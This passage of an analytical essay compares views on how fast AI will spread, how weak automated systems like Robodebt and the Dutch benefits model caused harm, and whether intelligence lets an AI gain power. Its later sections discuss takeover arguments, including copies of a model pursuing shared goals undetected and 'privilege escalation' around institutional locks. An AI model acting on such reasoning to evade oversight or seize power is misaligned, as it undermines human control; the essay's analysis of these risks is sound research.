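The example shows that a powerful technology can have small effects for a long time, but not that AI will also need 40 years. Factory owners had to rebuild, whereas most firms can use a language model on the computers they already have. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people now get new AI tools almost instantly, but in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they say this has probably made diffusion only slightly faster. It matters more to their critics that AI might help people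 redesign a factory, which electricity could not do.

### Why AGI would not be a milestone

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) often means a single system that can do all economically valuable work. People sometimes compare the effort to build it with the Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the comparison because they think AGI will lack two properties of the bomb. The bomb's explosion made success obvious to its builders, and its use had an immediate effect, helping to end the Second World War quickly.

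Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone will be able to observe the moment AGI arrives. A system could meet a definition based on exam scores without being much use at work. Another definition, doing most jobs better than people, describes the economy as much as the system. No matter how capable an AI was, it couldn't do the whole job of a medical researcher unless society let it run experiments on patients. They also expect that as machines take over a task, its price will fall and people will turn to other work, so the list of economically valuable tasks used to define AGI will keep changing.

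Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AGI to have an immediate effect either, because a company that announced it would still be at the first of the four stages. Other firms would have to build products on it, and their customers would have to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that if adoption takes decades, a country gains little from having the best model a few months before its rivals, and more from having firms and workers who can use it well.

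In *At a glance*, a list of their main essays, Narayanan and Kapoor summarise the argument as the claim that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. This seems right for the economy as a whole but less convincing for particular harms. If a model could find serious flaws in widely used software, a few skilled criminals could use it to do a lot of damage before most firms had adopted it. Narayanan and Kapoor do take narrower thresholds seriously. Their guide describes plans to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which evaluates AI agents, into an early warning system that would identify when agents had crossed thresholds for transformative effects in particular fields. They see crossing such a threshold as necessary for those effects but not always sufficient.

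Change could also be very fast without any identifiable milestone. AI Futures Project expects continuous growth, which it compares to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher than the one next to it but the slope is still too steep to ski down safely.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI transformative and compare it to electricity and the Industrial Revolution, though some readers have taken their word "normal" to mean that they expect little from it. In a 2026 interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk objects that a technology on the scale of electricity still seems pretty abnormal. Narayanan bases his answer mostly on the speed of change. If AI transformed work within a year or two, governments couldn't retrain people quickly enough and could only prepare for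 mass unemployment. If the change took several decades, ordinary policies would have a chance to work.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not predict that AI will stop improving. Many people became interested in their essay after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them in 2025, but Narayanan and Kapoor said in their guide that this interest rested on a misunderstanding. They predict that AI's effects will be gradual even if its capability grows rapidly, so evidence for or against their view has to come from what people do with the models, rather than from a disappointing release or a breakthrough.

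They also don't expect the effects to be harmless or easy to foresee. They point out that the spread of AI companions surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised. The original essay leaves out military AI, on the grounds that it involves classified capabilities and needs a separate analysis. This is a large omission, because AI Futures Project counts armed forces among the adopters that matter most.

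By 2026 Narayanan had added an explicit exception, saying in his keynote that the framework is correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but is not very worried about it. In the guide, he and Kapoor explain that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They also acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement happens.

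This exception is a large concession, because AI Futures Project expects recursive self-improvement. A reader could accept everything Narayanan says about electricity and still agree with AI Futures Project about the 2030s. The dispute would then be over whether recursive self-improvement will start and whether the systems it produces could overcome the obstacles in the outside world.

### Whether AI could do the work of adaptation

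AI Futures Project argues that advanced AI will spread quickly, partly because language models fit unusually well into existing work. A lawyer can consult a chatbot much as she would a paralegal, and she can get some benefit without reorganising the office. This makes the electric factory a less apt comparison.

The group also doubts that everyone will be cautious. Shortly before the group wrote its reply, the social network X released an untested update to its chatbot, Grok, which then called itself "MechaHitler". The company briefly took Grok offline, but millions of people went on asking it factual questions after it returned. This is evidence that some companies release products carelessly and that users forgive them, although a chatbot on a social network faces fewer rules than a medical device or a car.

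Self-driving cars needed decades of practice, whereas teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after 10 or 20 hours. AI Futures Project therefore attributes the delay to the amount of data current systems need, which could fall. If future systems learned as quickly as people, an agent might pick up a firm's unwritten habits in its first few weeks, as a new employee does.

The group's boldest argument is that sufficiently capable AI could do much of the adaptation itself. The group expects AI companies to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and to use it to remove other bottlenecks. For example, it might persuade officials to cut red tape, or help to design robots and refit factories.

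Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of these obstacles don't come from a shortage of intelligence. Their guide gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks, because it is hard to get institutions to change together. In Mounk's interview, Narayanan divides software work into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering it, which includes checking the code and taking responsibility for it. He says each takes about a third of the effort. By that division, a project would go only 1.5 times as fast if writing code took no time. AI already writes most of the code, but the number of employed software engineers is still growing.

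Mounk asks whether new companies could organise themselves around AI from the start, with no old habits to change. This seems to be one of the better objections to the slow view, because new firms can take customers from old ones even if the old ones don't change. Narayanan agrees that this is a key point on which he differs from critics who share his timescale but expect a larger transformation.

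AI Futures Project's case is most convincing for organisations that control their whole process, such as AI companies, and less convincing where a delay has a purpose. A drug trial takes time partly because doctors have to see whether patients stay well. A better model could improve the application for approval, but it would have no authority to approve the drug. To judge how much authority people would give such a system, or be unable to withhold from it, we need the distinction that Narayanan and Kapoor draw between capability and power.

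### What the adoption figures measure

Both sides cite statistics about current use but often count different things. Narayanan and Kapoor summarise their complaint as "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give a new ability to hundreds of millions of people in a day, and most of them may never use it.

They criticise a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, much faster than Facebook, Instagram or Netflix, because social networks are not very useful until other people join, and Netflix began with a small catalogue and required a subscription. According to their guide, ChatGPT apparently had only 200 million users a year later. They also report that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, less than 1% of users used one on any given day. Use rose dramatically after GPT-5 began to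 choose the model automatically, so a change to the product got many people to use an ability that was already available to them.

Even a count of weekly users mostly shows how many people have a use for the tool, since someone who asks for one recipe counts the same as someone who has rebuilt a business around the tool.

Hours of use are more informative than the number of users. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The study estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range imply that people got about 25% more done per hour with AI than without it, so the total gain was small mainly because people used AI for so few hours. AI Futures Project objects that time can be a poor guide to importance, since the average person spends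 only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and an official could get the numbers for a national tariff policy from a chatbot in one session.

The two sides also disagree about how widely doctors use AI. AI Futures Project relies on the study in which 76% of respondents used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which a majority used some kind of AI, but this included software that transcribes dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% the year before. The surveys evidently differ in what they count as use or in who was surveyed, and quoting only the headline number from either can mislead.

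More recent figures on businesses come from the US Census Bureau, which surveys 200,000 firms every two weeks. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charted the results up to October 2026, averaging six surveys at a time. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 40.7% had used AI in the previous two weeks, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49. The Bureau broadened its question in November 2025, from using AI to produce goods or services to using it in any business function, so these figures aren't comparable with those from September 2025, which ranged from about 7% to 13% across firm sizes. Under the new question, AI use has risen steadily since February 2026. The survey measures whether a firm uses AI at all, so a firm may be counted even if only one employee uses a chatbot.

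*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about their firms' use of AI and its effects. AI was in active use at 69% of the firms, but nine in ten executives said it had made no difference to employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years. More than two thirds of the executives used it regularly, for an average of 1.5 hours a week. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. These effects are modest for a transformative technology, though executives may not notice small gains and have no special ability to foresee large ones.

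A Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 small businesses found a similar gap between using AI and reorganising around it. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that the share using AI rose from 56% in 2024 to 86% in 2026, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. Some uses are becoming more serious. The share of AI users who rely on it for financial analysis and planning rose from 18% to 42%. All the businesses had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme, so they may not be typical.

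Of the owners using AI, 84% reported no change in their workforce. This may understate the effect on jobs, because a firm can need fewer people without dismissing anyone. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports that 26% of small businesses in another survey had skipped a full-time hire, ended a contract, cut hours or laid someone off in response to AI. About four times as many firms skipped a hire as laid someone off. Figures like these come closer than any count of users to measuring how work has changed, but they still depend on owners' explanations of their decisions.

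AI Futures Project suggests that the simplest measure of how much AI matters to people is how much they will pay for it, and says that this amount is growing historically fast. AI developers' revenue is stronger evidence than a count of curious visitors, since customers tend to cancel what they don't use. But revenue measures demand for the tool rather than its effect on the customer. The building firm would pay the same subscription whether it reorganised its accounts department or only asked for help with reminder letters.

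Statistics for the whole economy are the last to show an effect. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, noted in May that American growth was average and unemployment still below 5%, three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. That fits the slow view but is only weak evidence against the fast one, because both sides predicted an ordinary economy in 2026. In a joint statement, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor (2025) and members of the opposing camp agree that AI will behave mostly like a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, if it does. They also expect AI to keep failing at some routine real-world tasks through at least 2029.

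## The case that weak systems can do great harm

The other two positions are mostly about advanced AI. People who hold the third start from harm that has already happened, much of it caused by software that was crude even when it was new. They blame the authority that institutions gave the software and the fact that people had no practical way to object. They therefore focus mainly on two parts of the formula for harmful events, the number of attempts and the share that nobody stops.

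In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, O'Shaughnessy (2023) argues that AI can pose serious problems without being superintelligent, and that governments have limited attention to divide between present systems and hypothetical ones. The voluntary commitments American developers made that year applied only to models more powerful than any that then existed, so they would not have covered a simple formula used by a benefits office.

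### Why people trust systems that do not work

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, argue that much of the debate about AI rests on an unstated assumption that the systems in use work. They examined 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which an AI failure reportedly caused harm. Some systems attempted tasks that no program could do, and others had engineering faults or broke down in conditions their designers had not foreseen. In other cases, the seller had misled buyers about what the product could do. Because the researchers chose only cases of reported failure, their study does not measure how often AI fails.

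A Michigan program called MIDAS wrongly flagged more than 20,000 unemployment benefit claims as fraudulent. One claimant, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

A program that everyone knows is broken does little harm, because people ignore it. Redwood Research expects people to check a system less as it becomes more skilled, but a false reputation for skill has the same effect. If a salesman convinces the building firm's owner that a bad payment agent is reliable, nobody will check its transfers.

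This happened on a large scale in Britain, after the BBC exposed cheating in English tests for foreign students. The testing company, ETS, used voice recognition to look for people who had sat the exam for someone else. It classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office lacked the expertise to check these results but began cancelling visas. Experts on the two sides later put the error rate at between 1% and 30%. If those rates apply to the roughly 33,900 invalid results, between 340 and 10,200 people lost a valid result.

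A right of appeal is not much use if the people who hear appeals also trust the system. Idaho used a formula to set limits on care for people with disabilities, and at first refused to disclose it, calling it a trade secret. A lawsuit revealed that the developers had thrown out two thirds of their records because of errors and derived the formula from the rest. According to a description quoted by Raji and colleagues, the officials reviewing appeals considered it beyond their authority and expertise to question the result.

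The researchers criticize many critics of AI for making the same assumption as its promoters. They call these critics' fear of losing control of a highly intelligent system "extremely premature", because it assumes that developers can get AI to carry out whatever goal they set. That was reasonable in early 2022, but it is much less convincing now that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete long attacks in simulated tests. The argument about benefits offices has held up better, because improved models elsewhere don't help a claimant whose case goes through an old one.

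### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It began with pilots in 2015 and lasted until November 2019. A Royal Commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, reported on it in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints the report's overview.

The software compared the income people had declared while on benefits with what their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two differed and the recipient didn't explain why, the software divided the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights in the period, which was often a whole year. But the law based each payment on what the person had earned in that fortnight.

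Suppose a student earns A$1,200 a fortnight for half a year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the rest. The software spreads the A$15,600 over 26 fortnights, so the student appears to have earned A$600 in each. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight (an invented rule), the student seems to have been overpaid A$250 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, or A$3,250 in total. The scheme could add a 10% penalty, which would bring the debt to A$3,575, even though the student had declared everything correctly.

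The Department of Human Services had compared these records for years, but had used the comparison only to decide which cases to open. Its officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year and could ask employers for exact dates before claiming a debt. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week. Recipients now had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months. The department left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people online.

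In the pilots, only about 40% of recipients had made contact, so the department could have expected most people to end up with a debt based on averaging. By late January 2017, 76% of those in the online system, or 99,404 people, had one. The department could take the money from their benefits or tax refunds, or send debt collectors. The software had power over these people because the government issued debt notices based on its calculations.

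Several institutions could have stopped the scheme. According to the Commission, government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, but the proposal to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and said that no new legislation was necessary. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked in 2017 whether the scheme was legal. After receiving a misleading explanation, he reported that the scheme's rules reflected the law, and ministers then used his report to answer their critics. An appeals tribunal set aside some of the debts because an average could not prove what anyone had earned. But it did not publish these decisions, so the department could correct those cases and go on averaging everyone else's income. The government stopped basing debts solely on averaging only when it faced a Federal Court case that its Solicitor-General's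 advice implied it would lose.

The Australian government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people over Robodebt and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* reports that an inquiry found the scheme had caused at least three known suicides. The government had expected the wider package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost of Robodebt to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

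Robodebt is only partly an example of the functionality fallacy. Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* says that many people recognised the flaws but did not challenge the results, and suggests that a dislike of uncertainty was one reason. The Commission also found dishonesty and collusion to conceal the scheme's lack of a legal basis. By early 2017 newspapers were full of reports of demonstrably false debts, so ministers could hardly have continued simply because they trusted the software.

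### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority used a more sophisticated program. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a risk classification model that scored applications for childcare benefits by how likely they were to be inaccurate. The model was "self-learning", meaning it adjusted its scoring as it processed more cases. According to a post in the AI Incident Database, the model served as a first filter, and officials then examined the claims with the highest scores.

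The model's inputs included whether the applicant was Dutch, although the Dutch data protection authority found that nationality had no bearing on the right to the benefit, according to Compliance Week. Being on a separate tax authority blacklist also raised a person's score, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. An audit found that the tax authority had focused on people with "a non-Western appearance". The model could therefore give a person a high score because officials already suspected them.

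The tax authority and the courts applied the law so strictly that a parent who couldn't account for a small part of the childcare costs might have to repay the whole allowance. DutchNews' *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021) reports that the authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to pay back thousands of euros.

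Parents could appeal, but the Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld the strict repayments for years. According to Verfassungsblog (2021), the court did not begin to consider whether they were proportionate until 2019. Parliament was also slow to learn the truth because authorities had hidden information from it or misled it. The government resigned in January 2021, and that December the data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for its discriminatory use of data on nationality.

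The model selected whom to investigate, but people decided what counted as fraud and how much a family had to repay, so it is hard to say how much of the harm would have occurred without the model. DutchNews' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) reports that a parliamentary inquiry found that algorithms played a key part. However, families selected by a fairer model would still have faced harsh penalties for small mistakes.

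Together, the two affairs also cast doubt on human review as a common remedy. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Commission's view that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. But the Dutch system kept officials in the process, and according to the post in the AI Incident Database, they hastily marked high-risk claims as fraudulent. Human review is a safeguard only if officials have the time to disagree with the score and are willing to do so.

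### Chatbots and people in distress

Consumer chatbots are far more capable than Robodebt, but nobody has to obey them. Their influence comes from trust and reach, which is why some laws are based on a service's number of users as well as its technology.

In October 2025 OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations containing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The company was then reporting about 800 million weekly users:

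0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people a week

This figure counts people who showed signs of distress while using ChatGPT, not people it harmed. Many would have been in the same state without it, and some may have got help because of it. We cannot multiply the figure by 52 to get a yearly total, because the same person may appear in many weeks. OpenAI also warned that such conversations are hard to detect and measure because they are rare.

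To estimate harm, we would also need to know how often the chatbot responded badly and how often a bad response changed what someone did. Nobody has published a reliable figure for either. If it responded badly to 1% of these people, that would be 12,000 people a week, which is a serious problem even if most of them came to no harm.

The evidence that chatbots cause such harm comes mainly from individual cases. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI has denied responsibility, though it acknowledged that month that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, which are probably common among people who rely on a chatbot for company. One lawsuit can't show how often such harm happens, and a court may decide that the chatbot didn't cause the death. However, the alleged harm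 doesn't require unusual skill, since a fluent program that agrees too readily could do it if a vulnerable person trusted it enough.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

At the end of 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real people to show them in bikinis or underwear. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced in the 11 days from 29 December. It estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in that time, roughly 190 a minute, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

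The estimate does not measure how many people had their pictures altered without consent. The group did not look at the users' requests or the original photographs, so its total may include pictures of invented people and pictures that were already revealing. But even if only a small fraction of the 3 million pictures were of real people and altered without their consent, there would be a great many victims.

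Apps that remove clothes from photographs had existed since at least 2019. X put this ability inside a social network, where anyone could use it on a stranger's picture and publish the result there. On 9 January 2026 X limited Grok's image generation in public replies to paying subscribers, and a few days later it said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. These changes restricted who could use the model and for what, and X could have made them before the launch.

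Grok's images were harmful partly because they were convincing, so Grok is an awkward example for the claim that weak systems are dangerous. It fits the broader claim that harm depends on a system's reach much better, since even the most capable image model would have harmed nobody in this way if its developer had not released it.

### Whether better systems would cause less harm

Many of these failures came from too little capability, so one reply is that progress in AI will prevent similar ones. A program that could gather payslips and work out what someone earned each fortnight would not need to average their income. Better voice recognition might have cleared thousands of students. On this view, capability still matters a great deal, but greater capability reduces the risk.

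Chatbots provide some evidence for this. In an October 2025 post, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose hard cases deliberately and scored them automatically, so we can't apply the 9% failure rate to the 1.2 million people. The improvement may also owe more to a change in propensity than to greater capability, because OpenAI had trained the model specifically to respond better to people in distress.

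Better systems would help least where the task itself is the problem. Raji and colleagues argue that no model can determine from a face whether someone is a criminal, because appearance has no real connection with crime. They also consider predictive policing practically impossible, because police records reflect where officers have looked and what victims have reported, not where all crimes occurred. A more powerful model would only predict those records more accurately.

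Even accurate predictions can serve a harmful policy. If every claim the Dutch model flagged had contained an error, a parent with a small paperwork mistake would still have faced a ruinous demand. In Australia, the government had correct legal advice before the scheme began, and recipients soon supplied plenty of proof that debts were false. A more capable system might have presented the same information more clearly, but ministers had reasons to ignore it. Most of the 57 recommendations by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) concern officials, lawyers and oversight bodies. For automated decisions, the commission recommends a clear way to seek review, explanations in plain language and rules that outside experts can inspect.

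Greater accuracy can also lead an institution to make many more decisions. Suppose officers who reviewed 20,000 files a year got 2% of them wrong, which is 400 mistakes. A program that got only 1% wrong but processed 20,000 files a week would make 10,400 mistakes a year. Its error rate would have to be 52 times lower than the officers' to keep the number of mistakes the same. An institution that kept reviewing 20,000 files a year would halve its mistakes by using the program, but the savings from automation usually come from handling more cases with fewer staff.

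The effect of greater capability therefore depends largely on whether the harm comes from a system's failure or its success. Better technology should reduce false debts if the institution wants to calculate debts correctly. It will probably increase the harm from fake sexual images, because a user who wants a convincing picture is more likely to get one.

### Whether the damage could become permanent

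The other reply is that these harms, though grave, do not show that a weak system could cause a global catastrophe. Robodebt hurt hundreds of thousands of people in one country, and a court case could end it. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that evidence of severe disruption is not evidence of extinction, since people in other places may survive and adapt. Anyone who thinks a catastrophe is possible has to explain why such a recovery would fail. The Australian and Dutch cases do not help explain this, because neither program could resist being cancelled.

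Defenders of the third position can accept this and still object to treating the damage as temporary. Returning the money can't bring back people who died, and compensation is slow. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in June 2026, and the law firm running the scheme expects the first individually assessed payments in mid-2028, almost 12 years after the weekly letters began. *Accountability and justice*, which called for the Royal Commission, says that robodebt also made people less willing to use and trust government services. People who learned to fear the benefits office may not apply when they next need help.

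Institutions can also keep making similar mistakes after a scandal. The Dutch data protection authority said in its report for 2023 that "very little has changed" since the parliamentary inquiry. *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (NL Times, 2026) reports that in May 2026 a state advisory body was still urging the government to stop profiling citizens on a large scale to detect fraud and crime. If many offices adopt such systems and lose the staff who could do the work without them, returning to the old methods will get harder each year. Some researchers think this dependence could eventually cause people to lose their influence over society.

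These two cases are better evidence of slow recovery than of permanent damage. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, called the Dutch failings "serious and systemic" and said they involved all branches of government, but it concluded that the rule-of-law mechanisms did eventually work. The argument for irreversible damage would be much stronger if the courts, ombudsmen and journalists who exposed these schemes had depended on the same software.

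## Whether greater intelligence brings greater power

Robodebt had almost no intelligence, but it had power over hundreds of thousands of people because a government acted on its calculations. People who fear advanced AI usually worry that a system will gain power through its intelligence, whether or not anyone meant to give it power. To judge how likely that is, we need to know how much of the power in the world comes from intelligence.

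### The argument from human dominance

Chimpanzees are stronger than people, yet their survival depends on what people decide about forests and hunting. The usual explanation is that people are more intelligent. According to the argument from human dominance, if intelligence gave us control over other apes, a machine that surpassed our intelligence by a similar margin could control us.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of how speakers argue about AI risk, sets out a similar argument in steps. AI overtakes human intelligence, and a much more intelligent agent can predict and exploit less intelligent ones. People therefore can't control it or negotiate with it, which leaves them open to manipulation and catastrophe. Four speakers made this argument, and twelve made a version in which the system also has goals that leave no place for humans. The second version is more complete, because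 being able to control others doesn't give an agent a reason to do it. For example, people could easily wipe out the remaining gorillas, but they spend money protecting them.

One objection is that human power has grown much too quickly for changes in the brain to explain it. People with brains much like ours have existed for at least 200,000 years, and for most of that time they had little more control over the world than other large animals. Their power grew enormously after the invention of farming and again after the Industrial Revolution. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this growth to better knowledge and tools. They say modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology.

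The reply is that chimpanzees have had just as long and have built nothing comparable. Both points can be right, because a trait that stayed the same can't explain when human power rose but can explain why humans gained it and chimpanzees didn't. Intelligence seems to have been necessary for culture to accumulate, and that accumulation produced most of the power.

An AI system would not need to repeat this history, because it can learn from what people have already written down. The long delay before humans became powerful is therefore a poor guide to how long AI would take. But people have also accumulated property and institutions, which an AI system would not acquire by reading.

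The blog post *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* uses the term "keyholder" power for the power people have because institutions give them access. A billionaire is powerful because banks respond to her signature, and an equally clever person with a different signature can't move the money. In computer security, privilege escalation means getting more access than the owner of a system intended. The post suggests that intelligence helps people do this in the wider world, by finding ways around locks they have no key to. AI would enter a world full of such locks, which early humans did not face when they overtook other apes.

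The author still thinks a sufficiently superior system could make a sudden jump in power, perhaps by inventing a technology that let it bypass human institutions altogether. But they aren't sure any individual has made such a jump since people began allocating resources through property and rank.

The post also suggests that power usually grows in proportion to the power someone already has, so a newcomer needs greater skill to make up for a late start. For example, if an established investor has €1 million and earns 5% a year, a newcomer who has €1,000 and earns 20% needs about 52 years to catch up. A newcomer who doubled the money every year would need less than 11. Much of the disagreement about a sudden takeover is about how much faster intelligence could make power grow.

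### Patel's two definitions of intelligence

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that people often confuse an AI that is brilliant at science with one that is good at gaining power. He considers two definitions of intelligence.

Defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains makes it almost the same thing as power. By this definition, the most intelligent people alive are probably Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, and Stalin may have been the most intelligent person ever. Patel accepts that such people are very competent, but they aren't what anyone has in mind when imagining superintelligence. The claim that intelligence brings power also becomes true by definition, so we can't use it to infer that a machine that is good at mathematics will gain power.

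If intelligence means skill at abstract reasoning, whether it brings power is a factual question, and Patel thinks the evidence that it does is weak. He notes that physicists don't run the world, and suggests that extreme power may be even less closely related to abstract reasoning than to height. A president is powerful because the government gives him authority and hundreds of millions of people consider that government legitimate. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead us because their designers isolated strategic reasoning and made it decide who wins. He doesn't deny that an AI could seek power or have a politician's skills, but he argues that developers are mainly training systems for work such as coding, and that being better at coding doesn't bring much authority.

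Patel's objection is a good one against treating a high test score as a measure of power. It is weaker against the argument from human dominance, because Patel compares people only with one another. Height is a poor guide to which professional basketball player is best because nearly all of them are tall. Similarly, a weak relationship between intelligence and power among people doesn't show what would happen if a system were as far above us in intelligence as we are above chimpanzees. Our only data on a gap that large comes from comparing humans with other animals.

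### Groups, firms and copies

Patel thinks intelligence matters far more for groups than for individuals. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who found that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with income, while a country's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well it does. Patel thinks this is because people in smarter societies save more and cooperate better, so much of the benefit goes to others. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire.

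Part of the correlation between national IQ and prosperity probably exists because richer countries have better schools and nutrition, which raise test scores. Patel's conclusion doesn't depend heavily on the national figures, however. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in normal capitalist ways, and thinks this is a better picture of the future than a single AI that outwits humanity.

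A commenter on Patel's essay replies that an AI might never be alone, because a developer with enough computing power can run thousands of nearly identical copies of a model that differ mainly in their tasks. Human groups have to combine the abilities of different people, so power goes to whoever can direct the others. Each copy, by contrast, might have both a physicist's understanding of nature and a politician's understanding of people. If the copies had goals of their own, they might pursue them together in ways that people would struggle to prevent or even detect.

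Patel's evidence about groups supports this reply. If groups of intelligent people become powerful, it matters a great deal that a company can create such a group by renting more computers. But copying a system doesn't copy anyone's trust in it or give it more authority. Ten thousand copies of the building firm's payment agent could still make only the payments the owner allowed. An automated firm would face fewer such limits because it would already have customers, a bank account and legal protection. The route Patel considers likelier could therefore provide much of what a lone schemer would lack, so it is less reassuring than it sounds.

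### How much room there is above human ability

Narayanan and Kapoor would drop the word "intelligence" from the debate. They say power is what matters, and they restate the worry in two steps, first that growing capability gives AI systems more power, and second that this power leads to a loss of human control.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capability will probably keep increasing indefinitely. People who worry about superintelligence tend to doubt that anyone could stop a very capable system from gaining dangerous power, so they concentrate on giving it safe goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would intervene earlier, by limiting what capable systems can control. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* treats such external limits as desirable, so their claim is partly a recommendation. If a hospital lets an AI system prescribe drugs without a doctor's approval, it removes one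 of the limits their forecast depends on.

They also see no useful sense in which AI will be more intelligent than people who use AI. Chess is an exception, since a human partner can hardly improve on the program's move, but they attribute this to the program's speed, which is irrelevant in most work. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part while people control the whole system.

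"AI as Normal Technology" expects a high "irreducible error" in many fields, meaning mistakes that nobody can avoid because the outcome is partly random. It predicts that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams of people using simple software, at forecasting political events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion is quite narrow. Some tests of persuasion measure only whether people believe a claim or will give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly. A model could be much better than any human fundraiser and still be unable to persuade a bank employee to hand over the keys to the vault.

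AI Futures Project answers the complaint about the word "intelligence" with a 2017 parody, *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, which uses the usual arguments against superintelligence to argue that no machine can be larger than a person. A jumbo jet is obviously larger than a person, even though size has several dimensions and it is unclear whether a snake 40 feet long and 6 inches wide is larger than a man. Similarly, Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew, even though there may be no answer to whether he was smarter than Einstein.

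The group accepts that some forecasting error is irreducible but sees no reason why the best humans should already be at that limit. In 1980 the best forecasters might have seemed to be professional pundits. Researchers later found amateurs who did better, and then teams and software that did better still. The group admits that forecasting is a well-chosen example and may have little room left for improvement.

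Mathematics does set some limits on prediction, however intelligent the forecaster. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in measurement grow exponentially, so

extra forecasting time = doubling time of the error × log₂(improvement in measurement)

Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. Measuring the weather twice as accurately then extends the useful forecast by two days, and measuring it 1,000 times as accurately extends the forecast by only about 20 days. If human affairs are similarly chaotic, even a superintelligence couldn't plan the next decade in detail and expect events to follow the plan.

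An agent can sometimes deal with something it can't predict. People can't forecast rain a month ahead, but they can build roofs. A system that watched events and kept correcting its plans would need much less foresight than one that had to get everything right at the start. Chaos therefore gives more reason to doubt that an AI could carry out a flawless secret plan than to doubt that it could be a capable opponent. The AI Futures Project seems right that human ability isn't a natural limit, but a system that exceeded it would still need some way to turn its skill into control.

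### Power to act and power over people

Even if an AI system gained a great deal of power, people wouldn't necessarily lose any. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes "power to", the capacity to do a broad range of things, from "power over", the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't.

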